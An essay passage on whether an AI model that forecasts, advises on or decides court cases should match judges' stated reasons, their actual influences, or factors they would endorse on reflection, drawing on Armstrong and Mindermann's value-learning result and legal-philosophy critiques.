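Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any set of values, some planner turns those values into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the person values. Such a planner is silly, but the behaviour alone can't rule it out.

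Suppose a judge upholds the unpleasant general's conviction and would have reversed the likeable one's. Here are three accounts of that judge:

| What the judge values | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Following the law | Dislike distorts how the judge reads the precedent |
| Leniency for people who show remorse | Nothing |
| Defying the law | The judge usually does the opposite of what they want, except when dislike interferes |

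The accounts can be specified so that they all predict the same vote in any given version of the case. Researchers could then test a million versions without ruling out any of the accounts.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By that measure, the account in which the judge wants to defy the law is about as simple as the one in which the judge wants to follow it, because the program only needs a minus sign in front of both the values and the planner. An even emptier account, that the judge values doing exactly what the judge does and never errs, is close to the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that any account people would find reasonable is more complicated, because it has to specify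 when each bias operates and how strongly.

A model can't rely on caution either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever a model does, there are values for which its regret (how far it falls short of the best it could have done) is at least half the maximum possible. Without further assumptions, the person's behaviour doesn't rule out those values.

People constantly judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs they could not have learned from observation alone, about what people probably value and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*.

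The result limits what the experiments with judges can show. Spamann and Klöhn's experiment is evidence that the choice of defendant moved votes, but calling this an error requires an assumption, such as that judges care more about following the law than about punishing people they dislike. That assumption is reasonable, and judges' opinions support it. But trusting what judges say about their values over what they do is also a normative assumption. Stated reasons are useful even to someone who thinks AI models should not match them, because they help identify which influences on judges are errors.

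Better experiments can help, but only when combined with such assumptions. Suppose researchers repeated the war crimes appeal and let judges shorten the sentence. If judges now upheld the likeable general's conviction but shortened his sentence, most people would conclude that the judges had wanted to show him mercy all along. That inference is sensible if judges choose actions that serve their goals. Without that assumption, some combination of values and mistakes could explain any result.

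Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, reach a similar result for a simpler case, in which an observer tries to detect bias in a person who learns from experience. Suppose a diner recognizes only half the good meals at a restaurant where 80% are good, and never mistakes a bad meal for a good one. This diner behaves exactly like someone who recognizes every good meal at a restaurant where 40% are good. An observer can't tell the two apart by watching their choices, even indefinitely.

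The observer can do better by intervening if the bias is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. After a long run of bad meals, a confident diner without this bias will stop coming, while one with it will explain the meals away and return. But a run of bad meals won't reveal the bias of a diner who fails to recognize half of the good ones, because that diner judges bad meals accurately.

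This favours experiments over court records for finding biases. It doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because Biechy and colleagues assume that the person wants good meals and that misperceiving them is a mistake.

### Reasons that would survive reflection

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to ask the experts. *Reflective endorsement* is a test of whether decision makers would still accept a factor after learning that it moves them. The argument for using it to set the target is:

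1. Experts' stated reasons leave out some good factors, and their actual drivers include some bad ones.
2. Experts who learn what moves them can use their knowledge of the field to judge which factors are good.
3. So a model should match the factors that experts would accept after learning of their influence.

The idea comes from *reflective equilibrium*, a method Rawls described for reasoning about justice. A person starts with general principles and judgments about particular cases, and adjusts both until they fit together. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) explains that in the wide version, scientific and philosophical background theories give the judgments and principles independent support, and a person can revise any of the three.

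A judge in the war crimes appeal might start out feeling that the remorseful general deserves some leniency, but also believing that what counts as a crime can't depend on who is accused. Research on sympathy gives the judge a reason to distrust the feeling, while a theory of punishment may justify considering remorse at sentencing. The judge could then conclude that remorse should affect the sentence but not the verdict. If the court can't change the sentence, the judge might also conclude that it should be able to.

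*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares this method to how developers already train language models. People's ratings of answers serve as the initial judgments, and developers revise them and a set of written principles in light of each other. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues suggest in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (2025) that algorithms could act as thought partners that help people get closer to equilibrium. A developer could estimate how much each factor moves judges, show them the results, and ask which factors to keep. The developer could then apply the revised weights to old cases, show the judges which rulings would change, and let them revise again.

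A factor that the experts reject can still affect a model's scores after the developer deletes it from the training data. Suppose loan officers gave applicants 2 points for each year at their current address and took 12 points off immigrants. Immigrants had been at their address for about 3 years on average and other applicants for about 9, so the average gap between the groups was 2 × 6 + 12, or 24 points. If the developer deletes the immigration column before training, the model can account for that gap only through years at the address. It could give almost 4 points per year instead of 2, which would keep most of the prejudice. If the developer instead trains the model with the column and then sets its weight to zero, the weight on years stays at 2.

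Gabriel lists six things that a developer could align an AI system with. The list is about AI in general, but most of the options have a rough counterpart in judging:

| Gabriel's option | Counterpart in judging | A problem Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Follow the exact words of a request | The system may be too literal, like the magic that turned everything King Midas touched to gold |
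| Expressed intentions | Do what the judge meant by the request | The person may intend something harmful or misinformed |
| Revealed preferences | Match the actual drivers | People make bad choices, and their behaviour fits many different preferences |
| Informed preferences | Match what survives reflection | Informed, rational people can still want to harm others |
| Interests | Do what is best for the people affected | What benefits someone can still be wrong |
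| Values | Follow moral principles that a person or society holds | People disagree about the principles and about who should choose them |

Stated reasons don't fit neatly into any row, but they are probably closest to values, since they express a profession's shared principles. Reflective endorsement is closest to informed preferences and has the same weakness. A judge might learn that dislike of a defendant moved their vote and be happy about it, but that wouldn't make the vote lawful. A developer would therefore have to combine reflective endorsement with limits that the judge can't waive, such as the applicable law.

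Reflection can also turn into rationalisation, as it did for the philosophers who adjusted their principles to suit verdicts they had just given. Armstrong and Mindermann call reflective equilibrium "underdefined and disputed" and note that trivial things such as the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. In one study they cite, some participants changed their minds about a puzzle in rational choice after researchers argued for one answer. The argument may have been good, but a developer who presents the evidence to judges could steer them in the same way without meaning to. Having different people present the evidence in different orders would show how much the presentation matters.

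Experts may also keep disagreeing. Suppose five of ten judges want remorse to take four years off a sentence and the other five want it to make no difference. A model that takes off two years would match the average, but none of the judges would think that was right. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a single moderate answer can hide groups of people with incompatible values. The paper treats human preferences as evidence about what AI should do, not as the final standard.

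Gabriel expects such disagreement to last and so looks for a fair way to choose principles that people can support for different reasons. In law, legislatures and higher courts already settle many such disputes, and a developer could follow their decisions. Asking only judges would be harder to defend, because the people they sentence also have a stake in the answer.

Despite these problems, reflective endorsement is the best of the three targets for a model that decides cases, because it lets people reject a factor that influences experts without discarding everything experts leave unsaid. But it can't replace research on what actually influences experts, because judges can't reflect on the effect of a defendant's grooming until somebody suggests that grooming may matter.

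### Whether a model can decide for reasons at all

Some critics think that a model shouldn't decide cases whichever target it matches. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues:

1. A judge's decision should rest on a normative rationale, meaning considerations that at least aim to justify it.
2. AI systems reach their outputs through statistical correlations, which don't aim to justify anything.
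3. So an AI judge's decisions are defective, even if they match a good human judge's word for word.

Suppose a court orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. If the judge answers only that missing lunch makes judges harsher, Tom has learned a cause of the decision but not a reason for it, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks he could fairly laugh and walk away. A truthful answer from an AI judge would also give only a cause, because it would describe patterns in data. Human judges only have to base the decision on some rule or legal value, even a bad one.

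The law professor Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view, that persuasive reasons are enough even if they don't explain how the AI reached its result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that in many cases no result is right before the court decides, and that the court's decision is right partly because the court reached it by reasoning, which persuasive text written afterwards can't replace.

Another objection is that human judges don't know their real reasons either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that this would discredit human courts without justifying AI ones. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also rejects the comparison between brains and algorithms, arguing that neurons correspond to a computer's circuits, while a judge's conscious reasoning happens at a higher level.

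But if neurons can produce legal reasoning without understanding law, it isn't obvious why calculations couldn't. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that algorithms can be reduced to their circuits in a way that human reasoning can't be reduced to the brain, which is a large philosophical claim. The argument also assumes that AI systems only predict what people would do or approve of, which is truer of a model trained on past rulings than of one that developers have rewarded for correct answers.

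Experiments can't settle the dispute, because Ebrahimi Afrouzi grants that the AI might behave exactly as a judge would. For the same reason, the argument doesn't favour one target over another. If it is right, it rules out every kind of AI judge but allows AI forecasts, since an economist's prediction needs no normative rationale. Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits that juries are a problem for the argument, because they decide serious cases without giving reasons, and it may apply only to trials without juries.

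In a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", US judge Kevin Newsom suggested that language models might help courts find the ordinary meaning of words. Pruss and Allen (2025) reply in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that someone has to decide which context matters before applying a legal term, and that this is a choice about values.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), for example, the US Supreme Court decided whether a 1964 ban on firing people because of their sex protects gay and transgender workers. Justices on both sides claimed to follow the ordinary meaning of the words. Pruss and Allen think the justices may have disagreed about whether public attitudes in 1964 were relevant context, a question no survey or model could settle.

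Even if a model perfectly predicted how people understand a law, a court could learn from it only what people think, not what the law is. The same applies to a model that perfectly matched judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi describes research by Balagopalan and colleagues showing that people's descriptions can differ from their judgments about whether a rule was broken. People are less likely to say that a post breaks a rule against hate speech than to say that it contains hate speech. If a developer asks people only whether posts contain hate speech and has a model apply the rule using their answers, the model will be stricter than those people would be.

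Pruss and Allen are right that choosing a target involves values and that nobody should present a model's reading of the law as neutral. But their argument doesn't rule out a model applying that choice once accountable people have made it.

### Whether the answer depends on the use

Much of the disagreement goes away once people say what the model is for. Weller and Barkett say the right use of their own score depends on this purpose. If an institution's policy is legitimate, a developer can use the score to bring a model closer to it. If the policy may be discriminatory, an auditor can use the score to see what the policy is, and a closer match isn't necessarily better.

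An AI model that forecasts a court's decisions should match the factors that actually move the judges, including the bad ones, and usually doesn't need to identify which are errors. That distinction can matter when conditions change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that two accounts of someone's preferences can fit past choices equally well and still predict different behaviour in a new environment, although some predictions hold under either account. If a new law lets appeal judges shorten sentences, the right forecast may depend on whether they had been reversing convictions out of mercy or because they misread the precedent.

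An AI adviser that relied on the same factors that actually move a judge would mostly repeat the judge's first reaction, including its mistakes. It is more useful to give the judge legal reasons to check, and a warning when something irrelevant may be influencing the decision. The judge can then reflect on both, much as Ludwig and colleagues propose.

When a model decides a case, it should use factors that the law allows and that would still seem right on reflection, and its explanation should name the factors it actually used. Deciding cases is the use that Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects to.

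Someone auditing an institution needs to know both the reasons its experts give and the factors that actually move them, because the aim is to find where the two differ. For example, an auditor who had read about the study of police photographs that Chicago Booth describes could ask judges whether they accept a defendant's grooming as a reason.

The weakness of this view is that a model built for one use can end up serving another. Suppose a $100,000 claim would have a 50% chance of winning on the law alone, but has a 40% chance because the judge will dislike the claimant. A claimant who sees an accurate forecast will value the claim at $40,000 instead of $50,000, and may settle for $10,000 less. The judge's dislike then costs the claimant money even though the judge never decides the case. A judge who sees a forecast of their own ruling may also treat it as advice. Developers who build a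 forecasting model for lawyers should therefore consider who else will rely on it.

### Three test cases

Remorse, hunger and a hunch about a witness show where the targets lead to different decisions:

| Factor | Stated reasons | Actual drivers | Reflective endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defendant's remorse | Counts at sentencing where the law allows it | Counts wherever it moves judges, including the verdict | Probably counts at sentencing only |
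| Time since the judge's last meal | Never counts | Counts if it moves judges | Doesn't count |
| An experienced judge's unexplained sense that a witness is lying | Counts only as a finding that the witness was not believable | Counts as much as it moves the judge | Depends on how accurate the sense is |

Remorse is a legitimate factor in some legal questions but not in others. A model that forecasts rulings should include it wherever it affects them. A model that decides cases should use it only on questions where the law allows it, and one that advises a judge could remind the judge which questions those are. Reflection doesn't settle how much remorse should count or how to tell whether it is sincere, and judges may keep disagreeing about both. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would accept remorse as the right kind of consideration for a judge, but would say that a model that responds to it has only found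 a correlation.

*The last meal* is the easiest case, if we assume that hunger affects rulings. No judge would defend hunger as a reason, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi uses it as an example of a cause that justifies nothing. A lawyer could use the effect to pick a hearing time, and an auditor should look for it. But someone who wants a deciding model to match every factor that moves judges would have to include it. The effect isn't just noise, because it returns before every meal and a model could learn it. To leave it out, the developer has to assume that judges don't value being harsher when hungry. Almost everyone would accept that assumption, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the rulings alone can't establish it.

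*The sense that a witness is lying* is the hardest case because it could be skill or prejudice. The judge may have noticed a real sign of dishonesty, or may just distrust people who fidget. Pruss and Allen's argument has less force here because whether the witness lied is a question of fact. Reflection alone doesn't help much either. Most judges would presumably endorse the feeling only if it were accurate, but they seldom find out whether it is.

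Researchers could check the judge's record on testimony that later evidence, such as a video, proved true or false. The judge might, for example, get the feeling about 6 of 20 liars and 16 of 80 honest witnesses. The feeling would then be informative, because it would raise the chance that a witness is lying from 20% to 27% (6 out of 22). But a judge who treated it as proof would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

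A model that reads only transcripts can't see what the judge saw. If a developer trains it on the judge's rulings, it may learn to distrust whatever tends to appear in the transcripts when the judge is suspicious, such as hesitant answers or a witness's poor English. An adviser could instead ask the judge what prompted the suspicion. The judge may then remember a date that didn't match, and the witness's lawyer can respond to that.
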